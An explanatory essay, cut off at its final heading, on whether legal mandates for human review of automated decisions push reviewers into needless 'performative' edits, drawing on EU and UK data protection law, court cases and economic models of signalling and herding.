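# Do human-in-the-loop mandates create pressure for performative intervention?

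## What is a human-in-the-loop mandate, and what is a performative intervention?

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a law, standard or policy that requires a person to review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. Governments have adopted such rules for facial recognition, official decisions about individuals and the use of force, and many organisations write their own for the AI systems they deploy. The reviewer is meant to catch errors and to be answerable to the people affected by the decision. Critics mostly worry that reviewers approve whatever they see. Researchers have paid much less attention to the opposite worry, that reviewers change outputs unnecessarily because they would otherwise appear to have no job to do.

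Suppose that a benefits office uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims and requires a caseworker to approve each draft before it goes out. In a typical month, 980 of 1,000 drafts are right. The caseworker reads each file, usually agrees with the draft and approves it. At the end of the quarter, a manager looks through the log, sees very few changes and asks what the review adds. The log doesn't record the care that went into the approvals. The following month, the caseworker starts rewording letters and slightly raising or lowering a few awards. These changes make the review look more useful, but they may not leave claimants any better off.

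That office is imaginary, but parts of its situation occur in practice. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive. In a workshop after six weeks, seven of the eight said they could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. After twelve weeks all eight said so, although the researchers had by then used the feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. The study documents discomfort like the caseworker's, but it does not test the caseworker's edits, because the tutors commented on conversations that had already taken place. The researchers also asked how the work felt and did not measure whether any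 comment was needless.

### Where the person stands

A person can have one of three roles in an automated decision. The first is to decide with advice, as a judge does when a defendant's risk score is one consideration in choosing a sentence. The second is to approve the system's finished outputs one by one, as a caseworker might. The third is to monitor the system and be able to step in, as a safety operator does when watching a dashboard while a fleet of warehouse robots runs on its own.

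The judge and warehouse examples come from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which sorts such cases by whether the process would still produce its output if the person did nothing. Baum and Laux call the person a "gate" if it would not and a "switch" if it would. The judge is a gate because there is no sentence without one, and so is the caseworker, whose approval is needed before a letter goes out. The warehouse operator is a switch because the robots keep moving whether or not the operator acts. Software that waits for approval has a gate, but software that allows a short time for a veto and then goes ahead has a switch, even though the two can look nearly identical on a screen.

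A reviewer's position affects what evidence their work leaves. A monitor who watches closely and rightly doesn't intervene produces the same record as one who has fallen asleep. Baum and Laux point out that the watchful monitor is still doing something, since they would have stopped a bad output had one appeared, but nobody can tell this from a log. Someone who approves each output leaves a record every time, but it looks the same whether or not they were careful. The problem is milder for the judge, because written reasons can show the judge's thinking even when the sentence agrees with the score.

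Mandates mostly concern the positions of the judge and the caseworker. They cover the monitor only where that person must review an output before it takes effect. The literature uses "human in the loop" more loosely, partly because the phrase has roots in aviation, the debate over autonomous weapons, and machine learning, where the human may simply be labelling data (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as anyone involved in an individual decision made together with an algorithm. This deliberately includes people who have no real effect on the outcome, because laws regularly put such people in the loop. Baum and Laux use the word "oversight" more strictly, so a person who clicks "approve" without judgment is in the loop but is not exercising oversight.

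The rules also vary in how strongly they require a real human contribution. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Meaningful input requires active review that can affect the result. Of the three kinds of rule, this one is the most likely to make a reviewer uneasy about a long run of approvals.

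### Overrides and needless changes

An override is a reviewer's decision to reject, reverse or alter an output. A radiologist who rejects an AI system's finding overrides it, and so does an editor who replaces one word of an AI system's draft. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, similarly requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article requires that a human be able to override, not that overrides happen.

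The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that a reviewer overrides, and override precision is the share of those overrides that improved the result. In the benefits office, 20 of the 1,000 monthly drafts are wrong. Suppose one caseworker changes 50 drafts, and 15 of the changes fix a real error. The override rate is 5 percent and the precision is 30 percent. A colleague reviewing the same drafts changes only those 15, for an override rate of 1.5 percent and a precision of 100 percent. Both caught the same 15 errors and missed the same five, but a manager who looks only at the override rate will think the first caseworker is more than three times as diligent.

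The remaining 35 changes are needless changes because they did not improve the result, whatever the motive behind them. Some will have done harm and others will have made no difference.

If only wrong outputs can be improved, and a reviewer overrides more outputs than are wrong, precision cannot exceed the error rate divided by the override rate. If 2 percent of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the caseworker overrides 5 percent, precision is at most 40 percent, so at least 30 of the 50 changes are needless even if the caseworker finds every error. An auditor who knows the error rate can calculate this without reading the files. The method doesn't work for prose, where almost any draft could be a little better and "wrong" has no clear boundary, and it doesn't show the reviewer's motive.

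This is why a high override rate is weak evidence of good review. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that auditors check rejection and correction rates, since a declaration that oversight exists proves little. It also warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and that someone should look at the cases themselves. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests measuring the quality of overrides.

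### Performative interventions and their look-alikes

A performative intervention is a needless change that a reviewer makes to show that they are doing something. The change must be both needless and made for show. If a reviewer looks for something to change in order to impress a manager and finds a real error, correcting it is not a performative intervention, because the correction is useful.

Writers on AI oversight more often use "performative" and similar words for a different problem, in which an organisation keeps a reviewer for appearances. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls this "fictional human oversight", and *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, contrasts "ceremonial" review with substantive review. Crootof and colleagues describe a "stand-in" role, in which the human is a sort of proof that somebody has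 acted on the risks of automation, and they suspect that many humans in the loop currently play it. A performative intervention, by contrast, is an edit that the reviewer makes for appearances. Keeping reviewers for appearances could lead to such edits, since people hired as proof of work have some reason to produce visible work, but Crootof and colleagues do not claim to have observed this.

Many bad reviews can be explained by automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even if the reviewer isn't performing for an audience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of this bias. People either fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they act on advice that is wrong. The paper also cites earlier research in which people made more such errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose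 accuracy varied. So as the drafts in the benefits office get better, the caseworker becomes more likely to miss the bad ones.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when the evidence shows it is more accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises research finding that people quickly lose trust in algorithms after seeing them err, and that the aversion is often stronger among experts. This is a problem for mandates, which tend to require expert reviewers.

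A person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, or neither. Kahn and colleagues note that a person free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms, and Green's review of the experimental literature describes participants who both discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. A reviewer with automation bias can also intervene performatively, for example by accepting the substance of a draft unread and then changing the wording so that the log records an edit.

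| Behaviour | Effect on the result | Reason behind it | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative intervention | None, or worse | The reviewer wants to be seen contributing | Needless changes become rarer when nobody sees or counts them |
| Honest mistake | None, or worse | The reviewer believes the output is wrong | Needless changes become rarer with better information or training |
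| Algorithm aversion | Often worse | The reviewer distrusts the source | The reviewer accepts the same output when it appears to come from a person |
| Justified correction | Better | The reviewer has found a real fault | Outcomes or independent experts confirm the change |
| Rubber-stamping (approving outputs without assessing them) | Errors go through | Overload, boredom, trust or indifference | The reviewer misses seeded errors, wrong outputs that a tester has planted among real ones |

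Real reviewing is less tidy than the table. The caseworker might change "eligible" to "probably eligible" in a letter because he or she misread the claimant's income, saw something in the file that the system missed, was still annoyed by a bad draft from the day before, or wanted edits to show at Thursday's quarterly meeting. The edit is the same in every case, and more than one of these reasons may apply.

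Even in a famous case, it can be hard to tell why people overrode a system. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues offer this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, but they also mention the extreme stress on the crew, and it is impossible to tell from the override alone how much each contributed.

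Some motives don't fit neatly into any of the rows. Faas earlier led workshops, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), in which twelve people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that marked student tests. Most of them began by grading every test again themselves, although their task was only to oversee the system. One participant blamed the layout of the answers for a return to "old habits". Some felt useless. Several groups wanted to add encouraging comments or smileys to the AI system's marking, which seems to reflect a wish to do something worthwhile for the students more than to impress an employer. These were design workshops with no mandate in force, and nobody counted good and bad changes, so they are evidence about motives and little else. Wariness can also produce small edits. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites research on reducing algorithm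 aversion by letting people slightly modify an algorithm's output. A token edit may sometimes allow a doubtful reviewer to accept the rest.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The idea that mandates create pressure for performative intervention combines three claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for all three.

Testing the claim that reviewers make needless changes requires the original output, the changed version and a standard for judging which is better. There is already good reason to believe the claim in at least some settings. Green reports that people's judgments about when to depart from algorithmic advice are typically incorrect, and that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. This evidence concerns the quality of overrides and does not show whether the judges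 wanted to look useful. Fear of releasing someone who then commits a crime would explain the pattern at least as well.

Another claim is that some reviewers make needless changes to justify their role. Even a large number of bad overrides would not establish this. To test it, a researcher has to keep the outputs the same and vary something that matters only to reviewers who want to be seen contributing, such as whether a manager can see who made each change. Asking reviewers about their reasons helps a little, but few will readily admit to changing a document to look busy.

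The last claim is that mandates increase this behaviour. Self-justifying edits could be common without any law causing them; business forecasters make many small adjustments to statistical forecasts without a legal duty to review them. A mandate could also increase the number of needless changes by putting more people in a position to make honest mistakes. To show that mandates increase self-justifying edits, a study would have to compare the same task with and without a required review, or under a rule that requires only a reviewer's presence and one that requires proof of the reviewer's influence. It would then have to find that the mandate, or the stricter rule, led to more needless changes per output reviewed, of the kind reviewers make only when others will see them. It would also have to allow for the possibility that the mandate pushes reviewers towards rubber-stamping.

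Hardly anyone has run such a comparison. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on human oversight consists mostly of conceptual argument and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Neither can show how a legal duty affects a working reviewer over months. The most prominent mandate, the AI Act, does not yet allow a before-and-after comparison either, because an amending regulation has postponed its duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

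## What do the rules ask reviewers to prove?

The AI Act's main oversight duties have yet to take effect, but European data protection law has separated real review from token review for years. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. Its modern version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied across the EU since May 2018 and restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that change a person's legal position or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a social benefit changes their legal position, and automatically refusing their online credit application affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the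 person has explicitly consented.

Article 22 restricts decisions that are "solely" automated. A decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the restriction, which gives the benefits office a reason to employ a caseworker, though the article doesn't require it to. The office then needs to be able to show that the caseworker's involvement is real, and a claimant who challenges a decision may argue that it isn't.

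### Authority, competence and influence

The EU's national data protection authorities adopted joint guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them in 2018. They require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The review has to be more than "just a token gesture", and an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Both phrases appear in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide to the test by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

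The benefits office can document most of this before the caseworker sees any drafts. A job description can give them authority to change the outcome, and training records can help show that they are competent. An access log can later show that they opened the whole file. Influence is harder to document because it depends on what the caseworker would have done with a wrong draft, which they can't show if every draft is correct. In an ordinary log, only an override shows influence directly.

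The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a pattern of agreement between credit scores and lenders' decisions in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a loan applicant a low score, and a lender refused the loan. The bureau argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. It also wanted to avoid a gap in protection, in which the bureau could decline to explain a score because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

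The judgment concerns the credit bureau's duties and does not specify how often a bank clerk must disagree with a score. A cautious bank might still conclude that near-constant agreement looks bad, even if its clerks check every score carefully.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers when it ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had examined the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The team had worked remotely, and the drivers had no chance to give their side. In a parallel case, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud scores in automated decisions.

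The Dutch authority went further in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator, CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Uber disagrees and has appealed. Its spokesperson told Reuters that company policy includes human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber lost in 2023 because it could not show that its reviewers had a real part in its decisions, and in 2026 the regulator found that there had been no reviewers. Neither decision depended on how often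 Uber's staff had disagreed with the software.

### Counting rejections

The Dutch authority, however, suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an algorithm's output. In the March 2025 consultation text of its guide, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens described this as a simple way to test whether reviewers' intervention is meaningful, and called the figure a starting point for further investigation. It also proposed giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy, following up complaints from the people affected, having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm, and planting errors for them to catch.

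The Dutch Data Protection Authority published the final version of its whitepaper on 23 July 2025, after consulting companies, experts and others. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), still lists override rates among the metrics for monitoring.

A very low override rate is a sensible reason to look more closely, but over short periods it is weak evidence of careless review. Suppose that each caseworker reviews 50 drafts a month and that each draft has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. A perfect caseworker, who corrects every error and changes nothing else, will have no overrides in about 36 percent of months, because none of those months' drafts will contain errors (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). A colleague who approves everything unread will never have any overrides. If the office employs equal numbers of each,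 a month without overrides is about 2.7 times as likely to come from the careless colleague as from the perfect one. If only 0.5 percent of drafts are wrong, that ratio falls to about 1.3, and a manager can learn almost nothing from a month without overrides.

Monitoring can also change how often reviewers override a system. The Dutch authority cites research on Polish public employment offices, which used an algorithm to profile unemployed people. The staff handbook warned that the system would record any change, and a trainer told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff feared punishment for mistakes and expected to have to explain a change but not an approval, so they rarely overrode the algorithm. If managers questioned long runs of approvals instead, changing something might become the safer choice, but the Polish research did not test this.

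The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, reported that the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had three serious concerns about how it selected people for checks. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow an automated selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did. The regulator asked for a plan to fix the problems by 1 December 2025. An official who reviewed selections properly but left no evidence of it could have contributed to this concern as much as one who did not review them at all.

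### "Actual impact" in the United Kingdom

The UK still distinguishes real from token human involvement, but less now depends on the distinction. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply retroactively. The old law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with a few exceptions. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, including letting people contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

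Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The most detailed account of this phrase is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Under the guidance, a reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. They should also assess the decision at a point that ensures "actual impact on the outcome".

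These criteria apply to every decision the reviewer makes about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

The ICO's phrase "actual impact" is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring a visible difference. Reading it as a requirement to change the outcome would oblige reviewers to alter every output, including the correct ones, because the criteria apply to every decision. A nervous manager might still read it that way, because the ICO lists the ability to influence the outcome separately, so "impact" could seem to mean something more.

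"Actual impact" probably means that the reviewer's conclusion must determine the outcome, whether or not it matches the system's. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement even though the manager acts on the flag.

In earlier guidance on AI, the ICO said that the law may treat reviewers' decisions as solely automated if monitoring shows that the reviewers routinely agree with a system's outputs and they cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed them. Routine agreement is not enough on its own, but it prompts the demand for proof. A reviewer who regularly makes small changes is therefore less likely to face that demand, even if the changes are needless.

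In the same guidance, the ICO asks reviewers to consider factors beyond those the system used. If they can see only the system's data, the ICO considers their review arguably not meaningful enough. The request is reasonable when a claimant's circumstances don't fit a form, but a reviewer with nothing to add may feel some pressure to find something.

UK organisations don't yet have final guidance to rely on. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and *AdTech 3.0*, the ICO's report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026, still described its guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming.

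These definitions affect how organisations classify their systems. Only 1 percent of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision making (ADM) in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects. The ICO explains that many organisations call their systems "decision support" because ADM, by definition, lacks meaningful human involvement. It also cites a government survey of businesses that use AI, in which 84 percent said they checked automated outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and don't measure whether the checks improve anything.

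Since February 2026, a British company has faced lighter consequences if a regulator decides that its reviewers are not meaningfully involved. It may be able to keep the automated process and add the required safeguards, whereas a company in the EU would have to fit one of Article 22's exceptions. If fear of falling into the restricted category leads reviewers to make needless changes, that fear should now be weaker in the UK. Researchers could in principle test this by comparing override rates before and after the change in the law, although they would need to know whether the systems had improved.

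### Rules that don't reward disagreement

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk based on their intended use, such as helping public authorities assess eligibility for benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it.

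Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control the logs. An organisation can show that it meets most of these requirements without citing any override. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start of these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

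Adding a reviewer can take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not release an organisation from the AI Act. In draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. The benefits office might therefore argue that Article 22 does not apply because its caseworker influences the decision, but its system would still be high-risk under the AI Act. A fuller log of overrides would not change that classification.

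Under the Act's clearest human-in-the-loop mandate, Article 14(5), reviewers even show that they took part by agreeing with the system. Suppose a facial recognition system matches someone on a street camera to a person on a watchlist. The organisation generally may not act on the match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and the system must log who they were. The two people could still approve the match without looking properly, but they don't need to change anything to prove their involvement.

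California's rules also leave room for agreement. The state's privacy regulator finalised regulations on automated decisionmaking technology in July 2025, and according to Rijo, businesses must comply with the relevant duties from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid these duties if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to "make or change" the decision based on that analysis. This definition has no equivalent of the ICO's "actual impact", a phrase that a nervous manager could misread. A reviewer who studies the case and then makes the decision the system recommended meets it.

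### Why a change is still the easiest proof

None of these texts sets an override quota or instructs reviewers to change correct outputs. Regulators also know that reviewers can make outcomes worse. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025), and the Dutch authority lists both algorithm aversion and automation bias as problems for reviewers. Content moderation, health insurance and weapons have separate rules.

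The incentive comes from the evidence that organisations can collect easily. One override, recorded with a name and time, shows that the reviewer had the power to change an output, knew how to do it and was willing to. An approval on its own shows none of this. A manager preparing for an inspection can count overrides in seconds but would have to open the files to judge the approvals.

The advice on protecting reviewers is also uneven. The ICO wants reviewers to be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding a system, which is a sensible response to automation bias and to workplaces like the Polish employment offices. But it does not give the same assurance to reviewers who check carefully and nearly always agree with the system. A caseworker who knew only this about the rules might reasonably think that changing a few extra decisions was safer than changing none.

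This argument is about incentives and does not show that any reviewer has made a needless change. The rules could also encourage timid reviewers to make useful overrides. Which effect is larger depends on how managers read the rules and how reviewers respond, so legal texts cannot settle the question.

Regulators accept reasons for agreeing with an output as proof of review, which is a good reply to the charge that they encourage needless changes. The ICO wants organisations to train reviewers to explain why they accept or reject an output. It also wants organisations to analyse those reasons along with the numbers of acceptances and rejections. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise expects reviewers to be able to justify either choice. A caseworker's note such as "Income matches the March payslip; phoned the claimant about the missing rent figure, and the award is unaffected" is better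 evidence of review than changing "eligible" to "probably eligible".

Writing such notes for 980 correct approvals, at two minutes each, would take the caseworker nearly 33 hours a month. The office could save most of this time by asking for reasons only when the caseworker overrides a draft, but that would discourage overrides, as it did in the Polish offices. If it asked for reasons only for approvals, a small edit would be the quickest way to finish a file. Asking for the same explanation in both cases removes that difference, but a busy caseworker may start pasting one sentence into every file, which is no better evidence of thought than clicking "approve".

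## Why would a reviewer change an output that is already right, and what does it cost?

Once explanations for approvals turn into boilerplate, a manager who wants to know which caseworkers are good has little to go on except how many changes each one makes. Economists have spent decades studying similar situations among fund managers, judges and executives, whose careers depend on people who can see what they did but can't easily tell whether it was wise. None of the models below involves AI or a legal duty to review. In these models, economists assume that people want to look competent and work out how they would behave. The models can therefore show that it makes sense for a reviewer to make needless changes, but not that reviewers do so.

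### The signalling argument

If a system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, even a perfect reviewer who checks 100 cases a month has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing to change (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The reviewer can expect four or five months a year with no changes, and each one makes them look more like a colleague who approves everything without reading it.

A single change would clear the reviewer of suspicion if the manager doesn't check whether it was right, and rewording a sentence takes only a minute. A second change adds nothing in this simple case, so we should expect one token edit in a month that would otherwise have none.

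Reviewers have reason to make more needless changes if the manager is also comparing careful reviewers with one another. Over 1,000 cases with ten errors, a skilled reviewer might find nine and a mediocre one three. The mediocre reviewer can match the skilled one's count by changing six outputs that were right. If enough reviewers do this, the manager can no longer learn anything from the count, but no reviewer wants to be the first to report no changes.

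The argument holds only if the manager sees the changes, cannot easily judge them and believes that better reviewers make more of them. The reviewer also has to care what the manager thinks and lose little by making a bad change. The system has to err often enough that a month without changes would look odd. People may also make needless changes for reasons other than impressing someone. Forecasters, for instance, may adjust figures because it makes them feel in control.

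### Fund managers who trade to look busy

*Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare* (Dow and Gorton, working paper 1994, journal article 1997) describes a fund manager with much the same problem as the caseworker. When the manager looks for profitable trades and finds none, the best policy is to leave the portfolio alone, but the client can't distinguish "actively doing nothing" from "simply doing nothing".

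Dow and Gorton explain why clients can't solve this by paying managers not to trade when there is no good trade to make. Such pay would attract people with no talent, and talented managers could collect it without looking for trades. Clients also can't fully punish bad trades, because managers' liability is limited. The best contract available may therefore lead managers to trade even when they have found nothing worth trading, in the hope of a lucky result. Similarly, a benefits office that paid caseworkers a bonus for leaving drafts alone would attract people who couldn't judge the drafts, and capable caseworkers could collect the bonus without reading them.

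Dasgupta and Prat (2003), in *Trading Volume with Career Concerns*, get a similar result from the manager's wish to keep their job. In their model, a good manager always learns what an asset is worth and a bad one learns nothing. In the equilibrium they describe, the client sees the trade and its outcome, then keeps only managers who traded correctly for a second period. A bad manager therefore buys or sells at random in the first period, which gives them an even chance of keeping the job. In the second period, with no job left to protect, a bad manager stops trading. The random trading also disappears if a contract can cover both periods, because the client can then promise not to replace the manager. If reviewers behave similarly, those with secure jobs or a leaving date should make fewer needless changes.

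The comparison with reviewers is imperfect. Dasgupta and Prat's good managers always have a reason to trade, so inactivity suggests ignorance. Good reviewers of an accurate system often have no reason to change anything, so their inactivity is much weaker evidence against them. Dow and Gorton also find that random trading may leave everyone better off, because it makes trading cheaper for people who need to hedge a risk. A claimant gets no comparable benefit from a needlessly reworded letter.

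But in Dasgupta and Prat's model, clients have to employ an active manager, even though actively managed funds do worse than index funds after expenses, according to research the paper cites. This assumption looks a lot like a human-in-the-loop mandate, which keeps a reviewer in place whether or not the review improves results. Based on the model, this could be enough to produce needless activity if the reviewer's job also depends on looking informed.

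### Judges who contradict precedent

A judge is closer to a reviewer, because a judge starts from an existing answer and decides whether to depart from it. *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) models this decision. Earlier decisions point to the correct answer with probability *q*, and the judge's independent view is right with probability *t*. The judge knows *t*, but the people who decide on promotions don't.

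If there were no appeals, a judge who cared only about being right would contradict earlier decisions only if they disagreed with them and *t* was greater than *q*. The same rule is hard for a reviewer of an accurate AI system to meet. Suppose the system is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer working alone is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree on a yes/no question, the system is wrong in only 32 percent of cases. Even this fairly accurate reviewer should therefore accept outputs they disagree with, unless they have another reason to doubt them.

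In Levy's model of judges who want a promotion, able judges trust their own views and so are more willing to contradict precedent. Contradicting precedent becomes a sign of ability, so less able judges do it too. The weakest judges hold back because the losing side may appeal, and a reversal would reveal their lack of ability.

When precedent is almost always right, an accurate judge should almost never depart from it. Levy finds that careerist judges whose own accuracy is above 0.625 still contradict precedent whenever they disagree with it. Levy assumes that judges' accuracy is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so they would contradict a nearly infallible precedent in about 14 percent of cases. They can risk being wrong because contradicting precedent makes a judge look so able. At the 0.625 cutoff, a judge who contradicts precedent and turns out to be wrong looks exactly as able as one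 who follows it and turns out to be right.

The problem gets worse when evaluators always learn the right answer. Levy compares them with evaluators who learn it only from appeals, and judges contradict precedent more often under the first group. Losing parties are more likely to appeal a surprising decision, so following precedent is safer when evaluators learn the answer only from appeals. That advantage disappears when they learn it in every case. If an office behaved like Levy's courts, checking overrides more often than approvals would discourage needless changes better than checking both equally, but careless approvals would be less likely to be caught.

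Levy also considers a higher court that sometimes overturns departures from precedent even when they are correct. Judges then contradict precedent more often, because a reversal is no longer strong evidence of a mistake. A manager who routinely undoes overrides to discourage them could likewise cause more of them.

Economists call this behaviour anti-herding, which means moving away from the accepted view to look better informed. Levy cites several earlier papers, including Levy's own from 2004, that found it in models of experts more generally. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* provides some field evidence. It used an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts that controlled what participants learned about the consensus, and found a significant tendency towards anti-herding. This does not establish that the departures from the consensus were needless or that the firms wanted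 to impress anyone, and no mandate was involved.

The tendency may also change with time in a job. In Prendergast and Stole (1996), *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, a manager makes investment decisions on one project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates their own information. Later they become too conservative and won't change their investments when new information arrives. A new caseworker might make too many changes to show that they have grasped the job. An experienced caseworker's conservatism would matter most when a claim came back for reconsideration, since changing the decision would mean revising their own earlier judgment. An office could check whether new staff make too many changes by comparing their override precision with that of experienced staff, provided that both handled similar cases.

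### Managers who copy each other

A concern for reputation can also have the opposite effect. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own useful information. In their model nobody knows which managers are able, not even the managers. Able managers tend to see the same things, while the others see noise, so two managers who agree look more able than two who disagree. An error also damages a manager's reputation less if a colleague made it too. Similarly, a caseworker who approves a bad draft can share the blame with the system.

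Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that copying doesn't usually require able managers to see the same things. A predecessor's decision is evidence about the right answer, and once that evidence is strong enough, a manager who wants to turn out right will follow it whatever their own information suggests. An AI system's output could influence a reviewer in the same way, even though the system has no reputation to protect.

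Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that whether managers copy or contradict their predecessors depends on how much they know about their own ability. In one version of the model, half of all managers are able, able managers always see the same thing, and each manager gets a private hint about whether they are able. The second manager copies the first unless an encouraging hint means at least a two-thirds chance of being able. Above that point, managers with encouraging hints act on their own information, and some of those with discouraging hints contradict their predecessor to look as if they had encouraging ones.

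In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) argues that when an employer can see an expert's action as well as its consequences, the expert may ignore their own information and do whatever people expect an able expert to do. Prat calls this conformity, but a reviewer can conform without approving the output. If able reviewers stand out mainly because they find errors, a reviewer can look able by reporting one, even when they believe the output is right.

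Prat's numerical example works neatly as a case of review. Suppose that half of all outputs are wrong and half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer recognises every wrong output, but when an output is right, they are as likely to think it wrong as right. Other reviewers guess every time. The manager eventually learns which outputs were wrong. If reviewers report honestly, the manager will form these estimates of the chance that a reviewer is able:

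| | Output was wrong | Output was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Reviewer approves | 0 | 1/2 |

An override never makes the reviewer look worse than an approval would, and sometimes makes them look much better. A reviewer who thinks an output is right therefore has a reason to override it anyway, so reviewers can't be relied on to act on their own judgment. If they don't randomise, the only stable outcomes are that everyone overrides everything or everyone approves everything, and the results are right half the time in both cases. If the manager can see only whether each result was right, and not whether the reviewer changed it, reviewers can do best by following their own judgment, and the results are then right five times in eight.

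A real system is unlikely to be wrong half the time, and a reviewer who overrides one that is almost always right will look foolish if the truth comes out. Prat finds that this fear deters people from faking. The more likely the consequences are to become known, the more safely an employer can also observe actions. The deterrent is weak when a log shows overrides immediately but the office learns whether they were right only months later, or never.

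### Which result fits reviewers?

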